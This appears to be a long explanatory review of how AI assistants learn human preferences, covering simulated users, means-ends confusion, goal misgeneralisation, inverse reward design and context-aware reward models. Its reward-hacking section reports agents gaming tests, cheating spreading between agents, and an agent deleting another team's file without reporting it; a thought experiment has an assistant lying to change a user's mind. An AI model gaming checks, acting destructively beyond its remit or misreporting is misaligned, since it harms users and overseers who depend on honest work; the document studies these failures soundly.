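Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks that looked impossible probably weren't. With only three tasks at each level, one or two such tasks could noticeably change the result. Chance is a less obvious explanation for the drop on the moderate tasks.

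The errors were larger for some groups than others. The table covers American participants who spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

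The average success rate with simulated customers was 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. This almost exactly matched the rate for speakers of Standard American English because the simulation's overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, even though it was wrong by nearly 12 points at a typical level of difficulty. As with economic games, a simulation can predict an average well without predicting particular cases well.

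For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the errors didn't cancel out. The gap between the dialects was largest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers could easily miss this.

The simulation was also misleading about why conversations failed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but 24% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40% and 62%, respectively.

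Some of those human errors may come from the study itself. A participant working through somebody else's shopping problem can misread the instructions or forget one of the items. A real customer might explain a problem badly but is less likely to forget which shoes they wanted to return. In both studies, people played customers with assigned goals and had no money or holiday at stake. The researchers measured the difference between a language model playing a customer and a person playing one, but not the difference between that person and a real customer, which could be larger or smaller.

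### Whether simulated people keep their priorities

To train an assistant for many kinds of people, a designer might give each simulated user a different personality description. This works only if the language model playing the user acts on the description. In October 2026, Abels and colleagues tested whether three language models did so, using 24 descriptions of what to care about and a condition with no description.

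Each model played three games with a scripted partner. One was a public goods game. In the second, players had to contribute enough to avoid a possible shared loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could run out. The models also answered 15 sets of questions about their preferences, such as how to divide money between two people. Ten of the sets came from established research, and Abels and colleagues designed the other five. They then estimated the preferences behind the choices. Apart from a constant factor, they assumed this reward function:

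$$U = m(1-k)\,X + mk\,Y + vE - q\,|X-Y|$$

Here *X* is the model's own earnings, *Y* is its partner's, and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *v* give the importance of money, equality and the environment, and *k* is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings.

Without a description, the models looked much more generous in the questions than in the games. In the questions, *k* was about a half, meaning that a model weighed its partner's earnings about as heavily as its own. In the games, *k* was close to zero. Suppose contributing a token lowers a player's earnings by 0.4 and raises the partner's by 0.6. With *k* at a half, contributing is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, so the player should contribute. With *k* at zero, it is worth −0.4, so the player should keep the token. The models also put less weight on the environment in the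 games.

When given descriptions, the models followed the broad priorities fairly well. The intended and estimated weights had correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in the questions. The details were less reliable. Descriptions meant to give money a weight of a third or a half led to nearly the same average estimates in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.98 in the game about avoiding a shared loss, but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

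Measurement problems may explain part of that last gap. Taking less from a shared resource protects the environment but can also increase a player's own earnings, so the same choice can fit either motive. The estimates were still useful for prediction, since a model of behaviour fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the language model followed its description perfectly.

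Each description had only one wording, so other wordings might have given different results. Still, the findings suggest a problem for training with simulated users. Suppose a shopper is described as caring mostly about the environment, but the language model playing the shopper keeps choosing the cheapest product. A judge given the description will penalise the assistant for recommending cheap products, even though the assistant has only seen the shopper choose cheap ones. The assistant could therefore learn to ignore what its users choose.

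### Rare situations

Simulation can also supply situations that are rare in real data. Alice's shopping records may contain no month in which she was short of rent, but a designer can quickly write many such months. The assistant can then practise noticing the problem without anyone missing a payment. It can also practise handling a user with dementia, a forged request or a customer who is about to miss a flight, any of which might take years to turn up often enough in real conversations.

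The designer still has to know which situations to write, and the simulated user's reactions come from a language model. Those reactions may be good enough when almost everyone would react the same way, as with rent and jewellery. Relying on them is riskier when people differ, or when they work out their preferences on the spot.

Even a simulated user that learned from real people can become unreliable as the assistant changes. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If those systems seldom asked people about their bills, the records contain few examples of whether people welcome such a question or find it intrusive. An assistant that learned to ask about bills would then be practising on simulated replies with little basis in real conversations. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulated user from time to time, or starting each practice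 conversation from a real one and simulating only a few turns.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, including easy and hard tasks from every area. If the same assistants do best with both groups, the simulation was probably good enough for that purpose. This is a sensible way to save money, but rare situations are the hardest to include because participants would have to be in them or pretend to be.

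The simulated users in these training experiments also keep the same goal throughout the conversation. The method doesn't require this, and a designer could write a user who asks for a necklace, hears the price and decides to visit her sister instead. To make such users realistic, the designer would need to know how often people change their minds and what prompts them to. Records of people carrying out assigned tasks contain very little of that information.

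## What goes wrong when an assistant takes a task's goal for the person's

An assistant trained on assigned tasks may act as if the task's goal were all the person wanted. The mistakes that follow have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another.

### Mistaking a means for an end

Suppose an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She might prefer the taste, or she might hate vegetables and eat them for her health. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

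They then show how much harm this confusion can do, using an example with three abstract states that is easier to follow as a story about concerts. Alice loves a band that seldom plays nearby. On each day at home, there is a 1 in 15 chance that tickets go on sale. If they do, she can spend the next day in the queue, which has a reward of −1, and the day after at the concert, which has a reward of 20. Then she goes home, where the reward is 0. She can also stay in the queue as long as she likes. The wait at home averages 15 days, so a full cycle takes an average of 17 days and brings a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 a day.

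Now suppose a program learns Alice's rewards from comparisons between short clips of her life. People tend to look ahead when they compare clips, so they will prefer one that ends in the queue to one that ends at home. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state it ends in:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V^*(s_T)$$

The partial return rule leaves out that last term, so it can fit people's answers only by giving the queue itself a high reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward for each state equals that state's value, apart from a constant.

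A state's value is how much better than average the future is expected to be from there. A concert day brings 20, compared with 1.12 on an average day, so it is worth about 18.9 more than being at home. A day in the queue brings −1 but leads to the concert, so it is worth −1 − 1.12 + 18.9, or about 16.8 more than being at home.

| Where Alice is | Her reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 0 | 0 |
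| In the queue | −1 | 16.8 |
| At the concert | 20 | 18.9 |

An assistant that maximises the learned reward will keep Alice in the queue forever, because queuing yields a learned reward of 16.8 a day, whereas taking her to concerts averages (16.8 + 18.9) / 17, or 2.1. Her actual reward for queuing forever is −1 a day, the worst possible result.

A much smaller confusion can have the same effect. Suppose the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value:

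$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

With these numbers, the assistant gets stuck once β reaches about 13%, because a day in the queue then scores 1.31 and the full cycle averages 1.24. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of confusion, however small, the assistant will get stuck if the prize is big enough and the chance to win it is rare enough.

This result seems to conflict with the finding by Knox and colleagues that a program can wrongly treat advantage as reward and still choose the best actions. But an advantage scores a decision, and staying in the queue is a bad one, with an advantage of about −2.1. A reward model that scores only states cannot score that decision separately from the state.

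In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, one program playing Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model gave it a high reward for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists may begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then build up to longer periods. An AI therapist that learned from comparisons of transcripts might treat the one-minute exercise as a goal in itself. It could then repeat the exercise indefinitely, especially since a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward.

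This error is often hard to see in tasks with a fixed goal. Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning* that in chess, everyone knows protecting the queen matters only as a means to winning, so a designer can reward the result alone without having to infer which is the means and which is the end. In many other games, rewarding the means does no harm, because the player soon reaches the goal and can do so again. It can even speed up learning, as it may have done for the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments. When the error does cause trouble, as on the ladder, it shows up in the game's score, but Alice's assistant has no score to check against.

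The proof and the ladder both concern preference data, but designers can make the same mistake when they write a task's scoring rules by hand. Marklund and colleagues describe a boat-racing program that earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle the same targets without finishing the lap. They caution that their exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings, and the therapist example is hypothetical. So there is strong evidence that this mistake can happen, but little evidence of how often it does.

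### Continuing after the reason has gone

A means to a goal can also stop being useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a small grid world in which a program gets a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which are worth no points but destroy a monster on contact. The best plan is to collect shields while there are monsters around, then focus on apples.

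The researchers trained one program on rounds of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters early on, but it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than a program trained on long rounds. The training feedback was correct, since the program earned points for apples and never for shields. But monsters were seldom absent during training, so always seeking shields worked almost as well as pursuing the intended goal.

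Training on rounds of 100 steps fixed the problem, because the monsters were sometimes gone before the round ended. The fix was easy for someone who knew that monsters were the reason for the shields. To make a similar fix for Alice's goals, a designer would have to know her reasons, and could not learn from records of a single context what would change them.

Shah, Varma and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranges Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, she usually met friends in restaurants, so her past choices fit both "book a restaurant" and "arrange whatever she prefers". During the pandemic she asks for a video call. An assistant that had learned the restaurant goal by mistake might remind her how much she misses the curry, then tell her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. This would be worse than an ordinary mistake, because the assistant would be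 using its skill to change her mind.

The shield result comes from a scored task and the scheduler is only a thought experiment, so neither shows how often a model trained on people's preferences keeps pursuing an outdated goal. The concern still applies to preference data, because people who compare plans for a dinner seldom say what would make them cancel the dinner.

### Goals that match only in training

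The shield collector is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a program gets correct feedback but learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Unlike a program that breaks down outside training, it remains competent.

Another program studied by Shah and colleagues had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could often follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing useful. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide skilfully and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. It did far worse than a program moving at random.

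As a program improves, it can also move outside the conditions it learned in. In another grid world, a program earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement helped. Once it got good, it cut down nearly all the trees and spent a long time earning almost nothing before it learned to cut fewer. An assistant that gets better at buying things for Alice could cause a similar problem if her old requests were harmless only because it fulfilled so few of them.

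The 2022 paper's only example involving human preference data is uncertain. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, then applied that goal to a harmful one. But OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, so some of them may have rewarded answers like this, in which case the problem was in the feedback.

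These examples show that a program can learn the wrong goal, but not how to predict which goal it will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from a program's training history. They trained programs to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a small penalty for every other step. Some programs then had a second stage of training with a different object. In the main analysis, they gave 108 programs a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 mazes for each pair.

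The programs had surprisingly orderly preferences. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per object correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage of training, programs still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them.

Brown and Young built a model that explains how this could happen. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its shape and colour. Training raises the value of each feature of the goal by

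$$\frac{T-V}{n}$$

where *T* is the value at which training settles, *V* is the object's value beforehand, and *n* is the number of features.

Suppose *T* is 4 and a program starts with no preferences. Training on red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a black cross, the program already values it at 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 to "cross" and 1 to "black". The black cross is now worth 3 + 1 = 4, but a red cross is worth 3 + 2 = 5. If offered both, the program would choose the red cross 73% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only black crosses.

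The full model also estimates how easily a program learns each feature. When the researchers fitted it only to programs trained in one stage, it still predicted fairly well what programs trained in two stages preferred. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to have mattered less than which goals the training included.

All of this evidence comes from scored mazes, with one type of network and a single run for each training history. It is a good reason to check whether an assistant's earlier goals survive later training, but it doesn't establish that language models behave the same way.

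### Learning to satisfy the scorer

An assistant can also learn to exploit mistakes in how people or programs grade its work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding program might write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. OpenAI uses the narrower term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards.

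An assistant may carry this habit beyond the task where it learned it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that language models that learned reward hacking in its production training environments became misaligned more broadly, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. That training used scored coding tasks, so the finding is evidence about what models can learn from fixed scores, not about learning from people's comparisons.

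Current models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. The figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

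Faisal describes a scenario in which someone asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This freed the space, but whoever asked presumably didn't want to disrupt a colleague's work. Like the necklace request, the instruction left out a concern that most people would take for granted.

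These rates come from tests on set tasks, and they don't establish what caused the cheating, because the models differ in much more than how much scored training they had. But the low rates of some models show that frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of how companies now train agents.

Cheating can also spread without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time.

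When Vaid added a sentence telling single agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated. Only 4 out of 68 cheated in a comparison group that worked in teams and didn't get the sentence. The sentence described how the system scored the work and gave no permission to break the rule, but many agents behaved as if passing the tests were the real goal.

Vaid then let agents see their teammates' earlier work. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

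In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Quick warnings from honest agents reduced the spread. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

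The agents' underlying models never changed during these experiments, so the cheating spread through what the agents read, which also limited how long it lasted. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen cheating accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

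Something similar happened among DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. If developers train later assistants on such a library, a temporary habit could become a lasting one, though Vaid treats this as an open question.

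Vaid's experiments and the DeepMind case both involve tasks with automatic checks. Preference data has a related problem, because people who compare answers are also scoring them and can make mistakes. Vaid cites earlier research in which models trained on evaluators' preferences tended to agree with users' opinions. An assistant that praises Alice's plan to buy the necklace might get a better rating than one that asks about her rent.

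### What learning from text and conversation changes

One reply to these concerns is that nobody trains a modern assistant on games alone. Scored tasks are only one of several training stages, as Brown and Young note, so the assistant may already have learned much about what people want through text and human feedback.

Learning from human writing helps a language model avoid many confusions of means and ends. People write constantly about eating vegetables for their health and putting up with queues for the sake of a concert, so the model is unlikely to conclude that Alice enjoys queuing. This protection is weaker if developers then train the assistant on a reward model that makes the mistake. Starting the reward model from a language model should help when there are few comparisons, but many comparisons interpreted by the wrong choice rule could still push its scores in the wrong direction.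 An assistant in conversation can also ask Alice why she wants something.

Text also covers many of the common reasons for dropping a goal, but a model may not use what it has learned. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of working out a sum with two unknown numbers by asking the user for each one. They then asked for 6 + 2. Gopher often asked a pointless question first, such as "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once it had all the values. Current models would be unlikely to fail at anything so simple, but in Gopher a pattern in ten examples outweighed both the instruction and ample knowledge of arithmetic.

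When two goals match only in training, text and conversation help mainly by adding variety. More varied training corrected the shield collector, and an assistant that has read about illness, debt and family quarrels has encountered far more situations than any game contains, though it may not have had to act in them. Brown and Young found that early goals persist, so concern for people learned from text might survive later training on scored tasks, but so might a bad habit learned early on. Their maze experiments don't show which is more likely.

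The reply is weakest against reward hacking. Vaid's agents were language models trained on vast amounts of text, and their instructions prohibited cheating. Many still copied an earlier cheat and gave the system's acceptance of it as their reason, so knowing what the person wanted was evidently not enough to prevent cheating. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why some models resisted, but tested only one Anthropic model and only on programming problems.

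## Ways of learning preferences that allow for exceptions

Alice's assistant buys the necklace because it treats her request, or a reward function fitted to her past purchases, as a complete account of what she wants. Researchers have tried several ways to allow for exceptions. An assistant can treat the reward function as uncertain, consider her circumstances, ask her, or draw on what people have written about money and rent. Some philosophers and computer scientists would go further and stop using her preferences as the target.

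### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt and not grass. The engineer tests the robot on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. The reward for crossing lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes its reward function literally may drive into the lava.

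Inverse reward design treats the function that the engineer wrote, called the proxy, as a clue to what the engineer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a set of weights *w* is the true one:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

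Here *w̃* is the proxy, *M̃* is the training environment, and φ̃ is the average amount of each terrain that a robot following the proxy crosses in *M̃*. The product *w*ᵀφ̃ is what that behaviour would be worth if *w* were true. The parameter β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies, *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of *w*, and *Z̃*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

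Suppose the proxy gives 10 for reaching the target, −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. On the training map, the robot can cross four squares of dirt, for a total of 6, or two squares of grass, for a total of 4, so it crosses the dirt. But perhaps the engineer doesn't mind grass, and its true weight is −1. The grass route would then be worth 8. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the engineer could have written only this proxy or one that sends the robot over the grass. An engineer who doesn't mind grass would have written this one with probability *e*⁶ / (*e*⁶ + *e*⁸), or 12%. An engineer who dislikes grass would have written it with probability *e*⁶ / (*e*⁶ + *e*⁴), or 88%. If the robot began by treating the two kinds of engineer as equally likely, it is now 88% confident that the engineer dislikes grass.

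The robot learns nothing about lava from the engineer's choice of proxy. The training map has no lava, so no proxy could have sent the robot across it, and the engineer's choice is equally likely whether the true weight on lava is −20, 0 or +20.

On a new map, the robot can either cross one square of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over five squares of dirt, which is worth 5. If the proxy gives lava a weight of 0, the lava route scores 9, and a robot that follows the proxy literally takes it. A robot that treats lava weights of −20, 0 and +20 as equally likely also expects 9 on average, so its uncertainty doesn't change its choice if it maximises the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot compare routes by their worst case. The lava route could be worth −11, so the robot takes the detour.

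They tested this in a simulated world where lava covered 5% of the new maps. Robots using inverse reward design crossed lava much less often than literal ones. The method still worked when the robot had only 50 numbers describing each square and no lava detector, as long as the researchers had fitted the proxy directly to those numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. A literal robot was then fairly likely to mistake some lava for the target. The inference was also harder for robots using inverse reward design, because the behaviour the proxy produced now depended on the categories, but the robot still had to explain that behaviour with a weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

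Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a drawback of the method: a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. An assistant that refused to buy anything whenever Alice's circumstances were new would never spend her rent, but she would soon stop using it. The experiments also involved no human designers, since the researchers chose the proxies themselves, in some cases at random. The robot can be uncertain only about differences that appear in its data, so if nothing there distinguishes a month with unpaid rent from any other, nothing will make it more cautious that month.

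Those results are nine years old. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) kept the central assumption but allowed the true reward to be one the designer could not write as a proxy. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system asks the user about the states it is least sure of. This is better than avoiding those states when one of them may be valuable, such as a pot of gold.

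Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives general conditions under which maximising any fixed but incomplete account of someone's preferences eventually does them unlimited harm. This happens when the things the account includes compete for resources with the things it omits. For example, jewellery and rent come out of the same bank account, so an assistant that values only jewellery will keep spending until nothing is left for rent. One remedy Hadfield-Menell proposes is to keep updating the objective.

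*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same caution to language models. It assumes that every reward model is imperfect and offers a way to calibrate how strongly a system relies on one when selecting its answers. This limits the damage from a faulty reward model, but it doesn't identify the situations in which Alice would make an exception.

### Giving the reward model the circumstances

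If the exception depends on a fact, a designer can include that fact in the reward model's input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the problem into two steps: work out the context, then judge the options in that context. If the context is uncertain, the value of an answer *y* to a request *x* is an average over the possible contexts *z*:

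$$u(x,y) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\,u\big((x,z),\,y\big)$$

In the earlier example, buying the necklace was worth 2 to Alice when she had plenty of money and −4 when her rent was at risk, compared with 0 for not buying it. If her rent is at risk one month in ten, the average value of buying it is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. An assistant that has learned only this average will buy the necklace every time, even when her rent is at risk.

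Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in a comparison is no larger than the sum of two parts:

$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \;\le\; \big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

Δ is the true gap in value between two options, and Δ̂ is the model's estimate of it. The true context is *c*, and *ĉ* is the model's guess. Suppose *c* is that Alice's rent is at risk, and the true gap is −4. With the correct context, the model would estimate the gap at −3.5, an error of 0.5. If *ĉ* is instead that she has plenty of money, the estimate is 2, an error of 6. The wrong context accounts for 5.5 of that error, so better data about her taste in jewellery would hardly help.

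Pitis and colleagues built a dataset to test the second step on its own. The better answer in each case depends entirely on the context, so a model without the context can only guess. For example, one request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza is better for a student in a nutrition class, while one about sales is better for a student entering a business competition. The table shows how often several models picked the right answer when they got no context, a sentence stating what the answer should contain, or a description of the situation.

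| Model | No context | Told what matters | Told the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on this kind of data | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The last column is closest to Alice's problem, because her bank balance describes her situation without explaining why it matters. All of the models did worse here, but training closed most of the gap. The trained model also improved from 67.9% to 78.7% on a dataset it hadn't trained on, so it had learned something about using context in general.

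Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the contexts and answers, and deliberately made the right choice easy once the context was known. People agreed with the intended answer in at least 95% of the cases they checked. Real exceptions are often less clear, and people might disagree about them.

Another approach is to give the model a record of the person's past choices and let it infer what they care about, but this can fail. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, gave reward models a user's earlier comparisons, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the record described someone with the opposite tastes. The models kept the same prediction in 86% of the cases they had originally gotten right.

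The models did use the record, since including it raised accuracy on one dataset's training examples from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on cues such as which questions a user had asked, and made little use of which answers the user had preferred.

Their own method turns each past comparison into a small change to some of the model's weights:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\,\mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{k}_i^{+} - \mathbf{k}_i^{-})^{\top}$$

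*W* holds the weights being adjusted, and η sets the size of each change. The vectors **k**⁺ and **k**⁻ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected answers, and **v** comes from the part of the model that produces the reward. The update raises the scores of answers like those the person chose and lowers the scores of answers like those they rejected. With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of the correct predictions. Accuracy on new comparisons rose from 53% to 75% on one benchmark, but only from 60% to 64% on another. The benchmarks' users were artificial. The models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may use such records better.

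This is a clear improvement in learning what someone usually likes, though it could make the model worse at predicting exceptions. If Alice has bought jewellery every spring, but only when she could afford it, the update will raise the necklace's score because it resembles her earlier purchases, even if she can't afford it now. The record of her choices needs to include her circumstances at the time, or the model will learn her habits better without learning when she would break them.

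### Keeping goals open and asking

In the assistance games described so far, the person has one fixed goal from a set that the designer knows in advance. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. The assistant keeps a set of possible goals written in ordinary language, and goals can enter or leave the set during a conversation. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and then add that it mustn't contain dairy.

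Exact calculation is impossible with so many potential goals, so their method, called GOOD, uses language models for each step. One proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation. Another compares pairs of sets and says which is likelier. Each set collects two points for a win or a loss, and the program estimates how reliably it wins as

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where α is its winning points plus 1 and β is its losing points plus 1. A set that wins nine comparisons and loses one scores 19 / 22, or 86%. One that wins eight and loses two scores 17 / 22, or 77%. The assistant acts on a set only if this figure is at least 85% and the estimate is precise enough. It can discuss the others with the user.

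In the first tests, the assistant filled a grocery basket or controlled a robot in a simulated home. One simulated shopper had a nut allergy and loved lemon drizzle cake, and another wanted a dinner like one from a mid-century kitchen. In the simulated home, one user liked a tidy desk and another liked having everything spread out. People and language models both rated GOOD above an assistant that didn't keep track of goals.

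*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, a later version of the paper, adds programming tasks and tougher comparisons, including one with an assistant that rereads the whole conversation. At least one version of GOOD matched or beat that assistant in every area, at a slightly higher cost per turn. GOOD's advantage was smallest in the grocery tests, where many baskets could satisfy the same person.

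In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Ma and colleagues gave the ranking method 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among the candidates, the method ranked it first every time, while simpler methods did so about 56 to 63% of the time. When a model had to come up with the candidates itself, the ranking method's accuracy dropped to 33%, about the same as the other methods. These were quiz questions, not people's goals, but the same thing could easily happen with Alice. An assistant may find it harder to think of the rent than to see that it matters more than a necklace.

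The framework also scores a situation by counting how many current goals it satisfies. Buying the necklace and paying the rent would each count for one, so the count alone gives no reason to prefer the rent. To favor the rent, the assistant would have to drop the necklace from its list or add a goal about Alice's security. The framework allows goals to change, but each simulated user had a fixed written profile. The assistant discovered more of that profile as the conversation went on, so the simulations didn't test whether it could cope with someone who changes their mind.

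Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives a more general reason for an uncertain assistant to consult people. Imagine that the assistant can act immediately, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person stop it. Let θ be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for doing nothing. If the person knows θ and stops only harmful actions, then proposing is better than the best alternative by

$$\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid \theta>0]\,P(\theta>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-\theta \mid \theta<0]\,P(\theta<0)\,\big\}$$

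Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the necklace is worth 10 to Alice and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Buying it without asking is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Asking first is worth 7, which is 6 more, because Alice will stop the purchase if the necklace is worth −20 to her. If the assistant were certain that the necklace was worth 10, asking would gain nothing. If it also thought Alice might refuse by mistake, it would do better not to ask.

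Alice doesn't fit the assumption, however, because she doesn't know θ. She believes her rent has already been paid. If the assistant asks whether she really wants the necklace, she will say yes. It needs to tell her that the rent is still due, and it can do that only if it already counts the rent as something that might matter. The REVOIR assistant, which weighs the value of a question against the effort of answering it, has the same limitation because it chooses its questions from a list of things the user might mean.

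*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the theory to people who make mistakes. The paper proves that an assistant will keep deferring to such a person only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A standard neural network provides a single best guess, which isn't enough.

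Benavoli and colleagues also find a problem with forcing people to choose. Alice may be unable to compare the necklace with a weekend away. If she has to pick one, she might choose the necklace on Monday and the weekend away on Tuesday. An assistant that assumes one of them must be better for her will interpret this as poor judgment, and then has less reason to defer to her about anything. They conclude that the assistant's model has to allow for options that a person can't compare. A simple first step would be to let people say when they can't compare options as they give feedback.

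### What language models already know about exceptions

With any of these methods, the assistant can take the rent into account only if something prompts it to. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people who couldn't pay their rent, so they could supply many exceptions that neither Alice nor a designer had listed.

Stuart Armstrong has made a careful case for doubting that it would be safe to learn a single reward function. He and Mindermann had earlier proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help enough, because it cannot even rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether this mattered in practice, since it would have been ridiculous to conclude that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won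 a game of chess against the computer Deep Blue in 1997.

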